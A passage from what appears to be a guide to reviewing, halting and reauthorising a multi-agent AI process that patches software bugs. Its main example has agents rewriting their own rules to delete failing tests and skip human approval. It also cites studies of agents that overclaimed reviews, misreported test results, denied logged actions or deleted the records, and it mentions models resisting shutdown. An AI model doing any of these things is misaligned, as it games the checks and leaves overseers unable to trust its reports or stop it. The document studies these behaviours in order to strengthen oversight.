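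An independent reviewer can make engineers less candid, though, because people who expect a grade have a reason to hide what they don't know. The prediction exercise only works if engineers are willing to be wrong in front of colleagues. One untested compromise is to give the outsider control of the evidence. She picks the cases, collects the written predictions before anyone opens a trace, and writes up the results. The engineers still make the predictions, follow the traces and carry out the drills.

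The agents should not supply the evidence either. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that the test results and error rates used to justify giving an agent more authority often come from the session that would gain it. The patch agents improved their pass rate by deleting tests, so the outsider should take her cases and the list of rule changes from records the agents can't edit, rather than ask the agents for a summary.

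Finally, someone at the review must have the authority to stop the process. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, say that reviewers need authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke access to tools, roll back staged actions or force manual work. Without it, people can approve but can't meaningfully intervene. The Australian Government's *Whole of AI lifecycle* also requires agencies to make a human accountable for decisions that result from AI agents. In the software company, this person is probably the head of engineering, because she can decide that a week of unanswered bug reports is acceptable. She could skip reading the traces, but if she also misses the decision at the end, the other reviewers can only send her their findings and ask her to act.

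### Deriving an interval from the rate of change

Some processes have an interval imposed from outside. US federal agencies, for example, long had to reauthorise their IT systems every three years, as GovInfoSecurity's *Abolishing the Triennial Security Reauthorization Rule* recounts. Where no rule applies, operators can start from how fast the process changes. Suppose each of the 12 steps in the patch process has a 2% chance of changing in any given week, independently of the others. Then

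chance of no change = (1 − p)^(n × t)

where p is the weekly chance that a step changes, n is the number of steps and t is the number of weeks. After 13 weeks, any one step is unchanged with probability 0.98^13, or 77%. All 12 are unchanged with probability 0.98^156, or about 4%. An engineer who remembers the process perfectly as it was on day 1 will therefore probably be right about any step a colleague picks, and almost certainly wrong about at least one of the twelve.

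The table compares four intervals under three assumptions: each review takes the three engineers two eight-hour days, it finds every change, and a change is equally likely to occur at any point between reviews. On average, a change therefore goes unreviewed for half the interval.

| Interval | Chance that all 12 steps are unchanged | Average number of changed steps | Average patches merged before a review finds a change | Engineers' time per quarter |
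|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 62% | 0.5 | 840 | 312 hours |
| 4 weeks | 38% | 0.9 | 1,680 | 156 hours |
| 13 weeks | 4% | 2.8 | 5,460 | 48 hours |
| 26 weeks | 0.2% | 4.9 | 10,920 | 24 hours |

Even a weekly review would find a change about one time in five, so the engineers can't keep the process map constantly up to date and have to decide how many outdated steps they could cope with if something broke. Reviewing every four weeks would leave about one outdated step by the end of the interval, and reviewing quarterly would leave nearly three.

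The most doubtful assumption is that the steps change independently. One edit to the instruction file can alter several steps, and a new model could alter every step that the agents carry out. If all 12 steps always changed together, the chance of finding them all unchanged after 13 weeks would be 77% instead of 4%. The chance for a real process is probably somewhere between. But a change to every step at once would make the engineers' whole mental model out of date, so they shouldn't wait for the next scheduled date to review the change.

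The 2% is also a guess until somebody counts the changes. If the records show three in the past quarter, the estimate is 3 changes in 156 step-weeks, or 1.9% a week. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from roughly 0.4% to 5.6%. Across that range, the chance that all 12 steps are unchanged after four weeks falls from 83% to 6%. The engineers should therefore treat their first interval between reviews as provisional and recalculate it after each review. They can leave changes they all knew about at the time out of the count, but should add changes that the version history doesn't show, such as a new data format from a supplier.

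The formula also gives equal weight to a reworded error message and a new merge rule. To account for the consequences, the engineers can ask how many patches go out under a rule that nobody has examined, and how much damage a bad one could do. The table's fourth column gives the patch counts, and the damage depends largely on whether the engineers can undo it. 5,460 patches may be tolerable if they can reverse a bad one in minutes, but even 840 may be too many if a bad one can corrupt customers' records. In that case, the better remedy is to have a person review such patches before they merge.

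The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk. It describes how the company Dayos sorts its internal IT requests. Agents handle the 60% that are low-severity and fully reversible, and a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. An engineer approves every action in the next 30%, and agents don't touch the riskiest 10%. The biweekly check is closer to an error audit than to a periodic review, but Dayos also based the level of human oversight on the stakes.

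Even a process that never changes needs a maximum interval between reviews, because operators forget. The formula doesn't set one in that case. Pilots' cognitive skills deteriorated after only four months without flying. On that evidence, three months is a sensible maximum, though nobody has measured how fast software operators forget.

For the patch process, a full review every quarter, plus a half-day in each of weeks four and eight to look at recent changes, would take the engineers 72 hours a quarter. The week-eight session would have caught the rule about deleting tests three weeks after the agents wrote it.

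### Events that should not wait for the date

Some events immediately make the last review out of date. Rise8, a software company, describes the ongoing authorisation of government IT systems as "time-driven or event-driven", and both kinds of trigger suit a periodic review too.

| Event | What may no longer be true | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A new underlying model | The agents interpret their instructions as before | Cases from the last review, run again |
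| Wider permissions or a new tool | The agents can affect only what the process map lists | The permissions, then a halt drill |
| An operator leaves | Somebody can explain, change and stop every step | The steps and commands that only she knew |
| An incident nobody can explain | The operators' mental model is accurate | The trace of that incident |
| A new user of the outputs | A mistake does limited harm | The rules that define low risk |
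| A jump in volume | People can keep up, and a stop works in time | The queue and the time a stop takes |

Zhang and Zhang give a longer list of changes that may make an agent's old authorisation stale: changes to its model or instructions, its tools, the subagents it delegates to, the phase of its task, the outside content it treats as trustworthy, or the safeguards around it. Any list of review triggers should include changes to safeguards, because a weaker sandbox or a disabled log may have removed what made the process acceptable. Their argument is formal, and they haven't measured how often such changes cause harm.

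An agent can also become unsuitable without changing. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested in ordinary market conditions. A severe disruption undermines those tests even though the agent is the same. The patch process would have a similar problem if a hospital started using the product. A display bug that was harmless in an office might hide part of a patient's record, and the low-risk rule would still let the agents patch that screen without asking anyone.

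If every edit to the instruction file triggered a review, the engineers would have little time for other work. Zhang and Zhang note that cancelling an authorisation after any change catches every harmful change but also rejects many harmless ones. They would instead ask whether the changed part can influence an action that needs protection. The engineers could apply this by moving the rules for testing, risk rating and merging into a separate file, where any edit alerts a person. They shouldn't let the agents decide which edits are important.

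An early review can be limited to what the event affects. After a resignation, the remaining engineers need to check the handover and the stop command, but they don't need to follow 30 patches. A new model justifies the full two-day review. Someone also has to notice the event, and that person often won't be an engineer. The sales team will know about the hospital first, so the company should make one person in sales responsible for reporting new kinds of customer.

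### What reviewers can take on

Reading all 10,800 patches at ten minutes each would take 1,800 hours a quarter. The three engineers together work about 1,560 hours a quarter, at 40 hours a week each, so they couldn't finish even if they did nothing else. A quarterly review takes 48 hours of the engineers' time. The total is 68 hours if the outsider spends two days on it and the head of engineering spends half a day.

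The review doesn't measure the error rate, but the company could add the 250-hour error audit to do so. Together, the review and audit would still take less than a fifth of the time needed to read every patch.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the general constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the time reviewers have. When organisations exceed this limit, reviewers usually hurry. The paper cites research that found that when promotions cut patent examiners' time per application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity of those patents was lower.

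Hurried review can also make the agents look more reliable than they are. Suppose 1% of the quarter's patches, or 108, are faulty. Reviewers who catch 80% of them will report 86 faults and miss 22. If they speed up and catch only half, they will report 54 and miss 54. A manager who sees only the reported faults will think the agents have improved.

Companies may also respond by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that set out to double its output with AI. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge, and the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so by that measure quality didn't suffer. The comparison of review times is correlational, and the AI-written changes may have taken longer because they were more complex.

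Reid and colleagues propose that organisations set in advance the maximum load each reviewer can sustain for each level of risk and period of time. They would then track how long requests wait, how many a reviewer approves per hour, how long she spends on each, how often she escalates or overrides, and how many planted errors she catches. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation would have to slow the process down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

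Each organisation has to work out how many items its reviewers can handle in a day. If three engineers decide that each of them can read 12 queued patches a day, at ten minutes each, the team's limit is 36. If the agents send 50 patches to the queue in a day, they have to slow down, because asking the engineers to read faster would defeat the purpose of the review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two safeguards for a coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The second nominally provides more oversight but has the worse outcome, because the reviewer tires.

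### Authorisation that expires

A quarterly review is easy to postpone when the process seems to be working. The company can prevent this by setting the process to stop on a certain date unless someone has completed a review and extended its permission to run.

Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe a mechanism that would suit this purpose, though they have not yet published test results. A human owner signs a standing delegation that states what the agent may do, how often it runs and when the permission ends. The agent can't act on this document directly. At the start of each cycle, separate software uses it to issue a credential that lasts only for that cycle. In the patch process, the software would issue the agents a new credential each day until the standing delegation expired.

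Setting an expiry date on an authorisation protects against neglect. In the earlier case, the only engineer who could revoke the agents' access had left, and the stop command pointed to a dead server. With an expiring authorisation, the agents would have lost access on the set date without anyone having to know a command. This works only if the agents can't change the date, so the company has to store it where they have no write permission.

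A fixed date doesn't account for changes in circumstances. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that a credential can still be valid after its task is complete. The events in the table above should therefore be able to end an authorisation early. The paper also warns that frequent renewal tires people and leads them to grant broad, lasting approvals, while infrequent renewal leaves outdated permissions in force.

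The main danger is an unplanned stop. Suppose two engineers are ill in the week of the review and the authorisation expires on Saturday night. The agents have just merged an urgent security fix but can no longer release it, and 120 bug reports a day pile up. The company can reduce this risk by letting jobs in progress finish, sending warnings well in advance, and setting the expiry for a weekday morning two weeks after the planned review. The head of engineering might also be able to grant one short extension, with a written reason.

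The process could also lose its authority in stages. Shajari suggests lower limits, mandatory human approval or a recommendation-only mode as alternatives to full autonomy. At full volume, mandatory approval would take nearly all of the three engineers' time, so the agents would also have to handle fewer reports.

For some processes, stopping is worse than running without a review. If an expired authorisation halts payroll, hundreds of people don't get paid because a manager missed a meeting. The expiry of such an authorisation should alert someone senior and leave the process running. The US standards institute NIST describes another arrangement in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), quoted in Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*. The organisation replaces the end date with a schedule on which an official must decide whether the risk of continued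 operation is still acceptable. This avoids a surprise stop, but the system keeps running if the official never decides.

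## Following the process from input to effect

At the start of the review, each of the three engineers draws the patch process from memory, alone, without opening the process map or the instruction file. The whole walk-through has five steps:

1. The engineers draw the process from memory.
2. They compare the drawings with each other and with the running configuration.
3. They list every change since the last review, and who or what made it.
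4. They follow selected cases from the bug report to the effect on users, and predict what happened before they look.
5. They correct the process map.

The order matters because an engineer can't test her memory of the configuration after she has seen it, and the outsider needs the list of changes to choose good cases. The first three steps take about half a day. If the engineers split 30 traces and spend 40 minutes on each, the tracing takes just under seven hours. The predictions take another hour, which leaves about four of the sixteen hours for correcting the map and for the drills.

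### Three drawings of one process

The drawings will differ, and reliability engineers, who keep large software systems running, have come to expect this. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* is David Woods's account of a New York workshop in March 2017. It builds on research by Woods and Richard Cook into how experts run complex systems, and on John Allspaw's 2015 study of teams resolving internet outages. About 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University examined three incidents that the companies had chosen.

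Woods points out that nobody sees running software directly. Engineers see screens that represent it and fill in the rest from mental models, which are incomplete, partly wrong, soon out of date and slightly different for each person. His "Woods' theorem" holds that the more complex a system becomes, the less accurate any one person's model of it can be. The theorem has no proof, and three incidents that companies picked from their own experience are thin support for a general law. But in all three, experts discovered dependencies they hadn't known about, and a common reaction was "I didn't know that it worked this way."

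The differences between the drawings are therefore the review's first findings. Suppose two engineers draw the second agent's criticism as able to block a patch, while the third draws it as a comment that the agents file and ignore. At least one of them is wrong, and none of them knew they disagreed until that morning. The outsider writes down the disagreement as a question to answer from the traces. She also notes any step that all three engineers left vague.

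### Comparing the drawings with what is running

STELLA describes an incident in which a running system behaved very differently from what its engineers expected. A company needed one new server for testing. The build failed because the available version of Apache, the program that answers web requests, didn't work with a new application, so engineers changed the build instructions to install the newest version. They thought this would affect only one machine, but an automatic updater checked those instructions every ten minutes and began installing the new version on several hundred servers, where Apache failed to start. The site stayed up because a few servers had broken updaters and kept running the old version. Some monitoring tools also needed Apache, so the engineers couldn't use them during the recovery.

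A map of that system would probably have shown every server updating itself. Anyone who compared the map with the servers could have learned beforehand that some were not updating themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about architecture diagrams, which describe the flow designers intended.

The engineers should therefore read the live settings rather than documents about them. For the patch process, these settings include the model version the agents call, the instruction file they loaded last night, the permissions of the account that merges code, and the stop command's target address. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold, and the engineers can use these parts as a checklist. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions, and it may include approval checkpoints. The scaffold gives the model its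 tools and memory. An engineer can easily draw all twelve steps and forget that the agents keep a memory file between jobs.

### Listing the changes

A version history covers only the files in it. To catch other changes, the outsider saves a full copy of the settings, permissions and instructions at the end of each review, and compares the next quarter's state with it. Any difference that has no entry in the history needs an explanation. In the patch process, the list might look like this:

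| Week | Change | Made by | How the reviewers find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Crash reports arrive in a new format | A supplier | Comparing old and new bug reports |
| 5 | Agents delete any test that fails twice | The agents | Version history |
| 8 | Only code that charges cards counts as billing code | The agents | Version history |
| 9 | The merge account can edit release settings | An engineer, for one afternoon | Comparison with the saved copy |

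The engineers should also compare the whole instruction file with the version from the last review, because edits that look harmless one at a time can combine badly. Before week five, a patch to the invoice code needed passing tests and a person's approval. The week-five rule let the agents delete failing tests, and the week-eight rule let them release patches without approval. Since then, the agents have been able to delete a failing invoice test and release the patch without anyone seeing it, which neither edit would have allowed alone. The STELLA incidents also each arose from several hidden weaknesses, with no single root cause.

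### What to examine

| What to examine | Why | A question for the patch process |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A process can go on working after the need for it has gone | Does the company still want patches for the app it will retire in spring? |
| Inputs | A change at the source affects every later step | Which bug reports never reach the agents? |
| Steps and decision rules | The rules determine which cases people see | What facts make a patch low-risk today? |
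| Instructions the agents have rewritten | No person chose them | Which lines did the agents write, and would the engineers have approved them? |
| Permissions and credentials | They limit the damage the process can do | What could the merge account change that it has never needed to change? |
| Dependencies | A fault elsewhere can stop the process or disable the tools for repairing it | Does a repair to the agents have to pass through the agents? |
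| People and systems that rely on the outputs | They determine what a mistake or a stop would cost | Who would notice by noon if patches stopped? |
| What the monitors do not watch | Faults there can last for months | Which steps could do nothing at all without an alarm? |
| Parts nobody can explain | Nobody can change them safely | Which line would no one dare to delete? |

The engineers reviewing the process have to check permissions separately from the traces. A trace records only what an account did, so 30 traces of the merge account merging code don't show whether it could also delete the release history. The engineers need the list of granted permissions from the access system and, for each credential, the name of a person who can revoke it.

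Circular dependencies deserve particular attention because they cause little trouble until something breaks. In another STELLA incident, the automated build service that a team normally used to change its systems failed, and the team recovered only because it had already set up another way to make changes. In a third, every command that engineers typed on a malfunctioning server hung until it timed out, because the program that recorded their commands for auditors was trying to write to a log that was blocked downstream. The patch process would have a similar fault if engineers could repair the agents' instructions only through the agents' own merge and release steps.

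To find what the monitors miss, the outsider can go through the twelve steps and ask which alarm would sound if each step did nothing or did its work twice. There may be no such alarm for the second agent's criticism. To check the purpose of the process, she can ask the head of engineering to state it in one sentence, then ask the engineers what they would measure to see whether the process still serves it. A count of merged patches is a poor measure if the aim was to give users fewer faults.

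It is better to record a part as unexplained, with a date and the name of someone who will investigate it, than to invent an explanation, which engineers feel some pressure to do. Some weaknesses will escape even a careful review. The workshop participants used the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that lie in the interactions between distant parts and that nobody can recognise until a failure reveals them. Woods knows of no specific countermeasure. A review can still shorten a failure, because engineers who recently examined the parts will have less to learn during it.

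### Choosing the cases

Thirty random cases will almost always include a path that one case in ten takes, but they are much less reliable for rarer paths. The chance that n random cases include at least one from a path with share p is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample of 30 cases has a 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, chance of including a path that 2% of cases take. Two percent of the quarter's 10,800 patches is 216, so the reviewers would more likely than not miss a path that the agents used more than twice a day. They would need 149 random cases for a 95% chance of including it. If the process had five such paths, the chance of including all five in 30 cases would be under 2%.

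The outsider should therefore choose from each known path deliberately. She might divide the 30 cases like this:

| Where the cases come from | Number |
|---|---|
| Low-risk patches, at random from the whole quarter | 10 |
| Two from each of five rarer paths: duplicates, faults the agents couldn't reproduce, patches rewritten after criticism, patches queued for a person, patches that engineers later undid | 10 |
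| Cases since the latest rule change | 5 |
| Unusual cases | 5 |

Some paths may be missing from the map. If the records mark each step consistently, a short script can group all the quarter's cases by their sequence of steps and count each group, without a language model. Any sequence that doesn't match a path on the map goes into the sample, even if it happened only once.

The unusual cases don't have to be dramatic. In the STELLA incidents, the weaknesses had existed for weeks or months before minor events or nearly normal conditions triggered them. A good candidate might be a bug report in two languages, or a job that timed out and restarted. The outsider should also include any case from the quarter in which an engineer learned that the process did something she hadn't known about.

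Because the outsider picks most of these cases deliberately, they can't replace an error audit.

### Predicting before looking

The outsider prepares 20 questions, each from a different case. For each question she shows the trace up to a certain step, hides the rest and asks what the agents did next. Each engineer writes down an answer and a reason without conferring. Answering also refreshes the engineers' memory better than rereading would. The outsider decides what will count as correct before anyone sees the answers.

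Suppose one engineer predicts 11 of the 20 cases correctly. Her score is 55%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 77%. An engineer whose true accuracy was 32% would get 11 or more right about one time in forty, and one whose true accuracy was 77% would get 11 or fewer right about as often.

The test therefore can't show whether she would be right about a third of cases or three-quarters. It is also too small to track modest changes. If she scored 14 last quarter, the fall to 11 could easily be chance. She would have needed about 18 for the drop to be convincing. But the score does rule out a thorough grasp of the questions she faced, because someone who could predict 90% of such cases would score 11 or lower less than once in ten thousand tests.

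Whether a score is good depends on the questions. If each has two possible answers, an engineer could expect to score 10 out of 20 by tossing a coin. If 18 of the 20 patches went straight to users, someone who knows nothing about the process could score 18 by writing "released" every time. The outsider should choose points where the agents could plausibly have taken several different actions, and compare the engineers' scores with the score from always giving the most common answer.

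The interval is also valid only if the cases are a random sample and the answers are independent. Neither is likely to be true. The outsider picked some difficult cases on purpose, so the score doesn't apply to the whole quarter, and one gap in an engineer's knowledge can cause several misses. Of this engineer's nine wrong answers, four might come from the rule about deleting tests, three from the narrower billing rule and one from forgetting how the agents recognise duplicates, with the ninth unexplained. This breakdown is more useful to her than the score because it identifies three things to relearn and one miss to investigate. If all three engineers missed the same questions, nobody on the team can explain the answers to the others.

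Engineers' confidence in their understanding of the process is a poor substitute for a score, although asking them about it would be quicker. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. A display designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

### Following a case to its final effect

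An engineer starts with the user's original bug report rather than the agents' restatement. At each step she checks what went in, which rule applied, which account acted and what came out. She continues past the agents' last entry until she reaches an effect that a user would notice.

Suppose a user complains that invoices show dates in the wrong format. The agents reproduce the fault and write a patch. One test fails twice, so they delete it. A second agent warns that some customers will now see a due date one day early, but the agents file the warning, rate the patch as low-risk, and release it the same evening. A week later, three customers report wrong due dates. The agents treat these reports as new faults and patch each one. The dashboard then shows four fixed bugs. An engineer whose review stopped at the first release would not see that the process itself caused the last three.

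The entire trace is worth reading because evidence of a mistake often appears well before the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by AI agents and found that 72% contained earlier evidence that contradicted the error. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A short description of the failure also leaves out the underlying error. In 44 runs, the agents had checked their work incorrectly, but the underlying errors included wrong decisions, fabrications, misread observations and garbled handoffs between agents. Each kind would have needed a different check. If the engineers write only "tests failed to catch the fault" beside the invoice case, they won't remember next quarter that the agents had deleted the test.

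Traces can also be incomplete. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes several causes: the recorder may log a request but not its outcome in an outside system, a program may crash before saving the records it holds in memory, and clocks that disagree can make events appear in the wrong order. The engineer should therefore confirm the effect in the receiving system for at least a few cases. If the log has an entry for a release, she can open the product and see whether the patch is there.

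### Using summaries written by AI

The engineers can't read every trace from the quarter, but a language model can read far more of them. It can group similar cases, suggest unusual ones to examine, draft the list of changes and find the entry where a particular file changed. These are good uses because a person can check each result against the records.

The patch agents' summaries of their own work are much weaker evidence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with logs that the agents didn't write, using 5,851 sessions from real software developers. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. When another model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Any summary omits things, and a typical session had 59 actions while a typical report made four claims. More worryingly, although reports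 matched what agents had done when they followed their stated plan, the further agents departed from that plan, the more their reports resembled it.

This tendency is particularly unhelpful in a review for drift, because the summary will be least accurate where the process has changed most. The study covers only coding agents, uses coarse measures, and doesn't show that agents intend to mislead. In one stark example, though, an agent reported that all tests had passed when the log contained only searches through the test files.

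Using a separate AI system removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but that system may not read everything either. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review and checked the record of their actions to see which files they opened. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agents left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either called the review complete in its final report or didn't mention the gap.

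The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely reported a complete review missed 58% of them. Agents that had opened every file missed 32%, so a model can still miss many defects when it does open everything. Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to be demanding and caution against applying the rates to other work, but reading a quarter's traces is a longer task of the same kind.

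Reviewers who use an AI summary can check it in several ways:

- Confirm from the record of its actions, not from its own account, which traces the summarising system opened.
- Require a pointer to a log entry beside every statement, and have a person open the entry.
- For a statement about a result, such as "all tests pass", look for the action that established the result. The entry should show which tests ran and how they ended.
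- Pick some entries from the raw log and see whether the summary covers them, since checking only what the summary contains will never reveal an omission.

People should do this checking themselves. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the logs supported claims in the reports, then judged 99 of those claims by hand. The model accepted 67% of the 99, while the researchers accepted 36%.

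All of these checks depend on logs that the patch agents can't edit. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), some agents denied in their final reports actions that independent file-system logs had recorded, and some deleted or overwrote the files that would have shown what happened.

### Correcting the map

The engineers write the corrections themselves, because if the agents updated the map, it would show their version of the process, and the engineers would get less practice explaining it. The engineers mark each corrected step with its evidence, such as a setting or a trace, and the date someone last checked it. Steps that nobody could explain stay on the map, labeled as unexplained. The outsider keeps the old map, the three drawings and a new copy of the configuration for the next review.

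The corrected map has to show that the agents delete tests that fail twice, because that is what they do, but recording a change doesn't mean that anyone has approved it. If the engineers only update the map, the rule will look like part of the design by next quarter. They should also mark every change that no person chose and list it separately, so that the head of engineering has to decide whether to keep or reverse it.

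## Testing change and stop, then deciding whether the process continues

An engineer who can explain every step on the corrected map may still be unable to change or stop the process. Two drills test whether the engineers can do both, and together with the map corrections they take up the four hours left in the review. The engineers start the change drill on the first afternoon because the agents edit their instruction file at night, and the change has to survive those edits. They hold the halt drill on the second day. Afterwards, the head of engineering decides whether the process continues.

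### What can keep running after a stop

Some AI agents have no documented stop control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), which can carry out tasks autonomously. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the deployment. The researchers didn't test the agents, so the four may have undocumented controls, and a documented control may still fail in a particular company's setup.

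If an engineer runs the stop command for the patch process, patches could still reach users that evening, even if the dashboard shows that the agents have stopped.

Suspending a scheduled process may not stop jobs that are already running. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, lets operators suspend a scheduled task, but according to its *CronJob* documentation, this doesn't affect jobs that have already started. An agent halfway through a patch would therefore finish and merge it.

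Agents may also have started other agents. Reid and colleagues describe how shutting down a supervising agent can leave the agents it launched running with nobody watching them. They recommend that a supervisor pass the shutdown on to every agent below it, and that each agent have a time limit after which it shuts down anyway. The time limit matters because a crashed supervisor can't pass on the shutdown. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to use a stop that works without the agents' cooperation.

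Removing the agents' access to the code is such a stop, but the agents can keep that access after the engineers decide to remove it. On AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing service, temporary credentials last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. If the engineers only prevent the agents from getting new credentials, an agent whose credential has twelve hours left could keep merging for that long, which is enough time for 60 patches at the usual rate. The engineers can also cancel current sessions, but this doesn't affect anyone who takes on the same role more than about 30 seconds later, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. An agent that restarts automatically could log in again and continue, so the engineers have to remove the permission as well as cancel the sessions.

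After the agents stop, other systems still act on what the agents have already produced. The release system needs its own stop, and a customer-support tool might keep promising users a fix within a day.

The engineer on duty may also hesitate because she doesn't know whether she is allowed to stop the process. The company can settle this in advance with a rule that any of the three engineers can stop it without asking, but only the head of engineering can restart it.

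A stop control that has worked before can still fail when operators use it on something new. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had a kill switch for quickly disabling faulty traffic rules. Its engineers had used the switch several times and had a written procedure for it. On 5 December 2025 they followed that procedure to turn off some test rules of a type they had never used the switch on, and this triggered a programming error that had gone undetected for years. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the outage lasted 25 minutes and that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it served.

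### Running a halt drill

A halt drill for the patch process takes about two hours and has six steps:

1. **Announce it.** The engineers tell customer support and the release team when the drill will start, what will stop and who can call it off.
2. **Stop the process.** An engineer who doesn't usually do this follows the written instructions, while a colleague notes the time of each action.
3. **Confirm that nothing still acts.** The outsider submits a harmless test bug just after the stop. She then watches the code repository, the release system and the access log for longer than the longest job takes and past the next scheduled start. She doesn't rely on the dashboard.
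4. **Run the manual fallback.** One engineer fixes a real bug by hand while another sorts the reports that have come in.
5. **Restart in stages.** The engineers let the agents take a few reports, check the results, and then return to full volume.
6. **Record the times.** They write down when someone gave the order, when the last agent acted, when the last patch reached users, when the fallback was working and when the process was back to normal.

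The manual fallback can't match the agents' output. If a fix takes an engineer two hours, three engineers can fix 12 bugs in an eight-hour day, while the agents fix 120. Most of the work in a long stop will therefore be choosing which bugs can wait, and the company needs a rule for that before the stop begins. The engineers also need to stay able to fix bugs without the agents. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skills to oversee the rest. The company could apply this by giving each engineer one bug a week to fix alone.

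Restarting deserves as much attention as stopping. When operators lift a suspension in Kubernetes, the missed runs start immediately unless someone has set a deadline for them. After a two-day stop, the agents could begin on two days of bug reports at once. But if a schedule has missed more than 100 runs, Kubernetes may not start the job and logs an error instead. An engineer who has practised only short stops might expect the missed runs to start and be surprised when nothing happens.

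The engineers can hold the drill on the live process, on part of it, or as a simulation.

| Type | In the patch process | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Stop all twelve steps for two hours | The real command, permissions and fallback | How people act when a stop is a surprise |
| Partial | Stop only merging and release | The controls on those two steps | Whether the other agents would stop |
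| Simulated | Stop a copy, or talk through a stop in a meeting | Whether people know the instructions and who decides | Whether the live process would stop |

A live drill is the best choice for the patch process because a two-hour stop delays only about ten patches. A payroll team can hold one between pay runs. Where any interruption could injure someone, operators may have to rely on partial drills and a realistic copy of the process. Some partial drills are impossible on a platform that can only stop everything at once, so customers should check for this limit before they depend on the platform.

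A team that has never stopped its process should start with a simulation, since its first live attempt may break something. Cloudflare worked up to a large drill in this way. Its engineers reached its systems through the company's own security products, so an outage of those products could also lock out the people repairing them, and only a handful of staff could use the emergency routes. In a follow-up post, Cloudflare says it built backup access for 18 key services, practised with small teams, and held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. The post is evidence that a large company found such an exercise practical, but it gives no recovery times and doesn't show how well the new routes worked.

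### How many bad patches get through

The times from the drill make it possible to estimate how much damage a fault could do before a stop. If every patch merged after the fault begins is bad, then

bad merges = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where r is the number of merges per hour, t₁ is the time until someone notices the fault, t₂ is the time needed to decide on a stop, and t₃ is the time until the stop takes effect. The patch process merges 5 patches an hour. Suppose it takes 6 hours to notice a fault, 1 hour to decide and half an hour for the stop to take effect. The agents will merge 5 × 7.5 = 37.5, or about 38 bad patches. At ten minutes each, an engineer will need 6 hours and 20 minutes to undo them.

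The next table changes one delay at a time, rounding half a patch up.

| Change | Bad merges | Time to undo them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 6 h 20 min |
| The stop takes effect at once | 35 | 5 h 50 min |
| Someone decides at once | 33 | 5 h 30 min |
| Someone notices after 3 hours | 23 | 3 h 50 min |
| Someone notices after 1 hour | 13 | 2 h 10 min |

Each hour saved at any stage prevents five bad merges, but only the first stage, noticing the fault, is long enough to save many hours. An alarm that cut the time to notice from six hours to three would prevent 15 bad merges per fault, while a month spent making the stop command instantaneous would prevent two or three.

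An announced drill can't measure how long it takes to notice a fault, because everyone is already watching. The engineers have to get that time from past incidents, or from harmless faults that the outsider plants. Six hours is optimistic for some faults. If one began at six in the evening and nobody looked until nine the next morning, the agents would merge about 83 bad patches before the stop took effect. The rule about deleting tests went unnoticed for eight weeks, from week five until the review, and the agents merged about 6,700 patches in that time.

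Assuming that every patch is bad probably overstates the harm. But even if only one patch in ten were bad, the engineers would still have to check all 38 to find the four or so that need undoing. Later patches may also build on earlier ones, so undoing a bad patch can break a good one.

Holding merged patches for eight hours before release would prevent more harm to users than any change in the table. With the delays assumed here, the engineers would stop the process after seven and a half hours, before any of the 38 bad patches reached a user. The engineers would still have to undo those patches, and ordinary fixes would be delayed by eight hours. Urgent fixes could skip the wait if a person approved them.

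### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Staff at the American broker Knight Capital saw signs of trouble early, but most of the damage occurred because they could not stop it. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the order's findings and paid $12 million, as the SEC (2013) announced.

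Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

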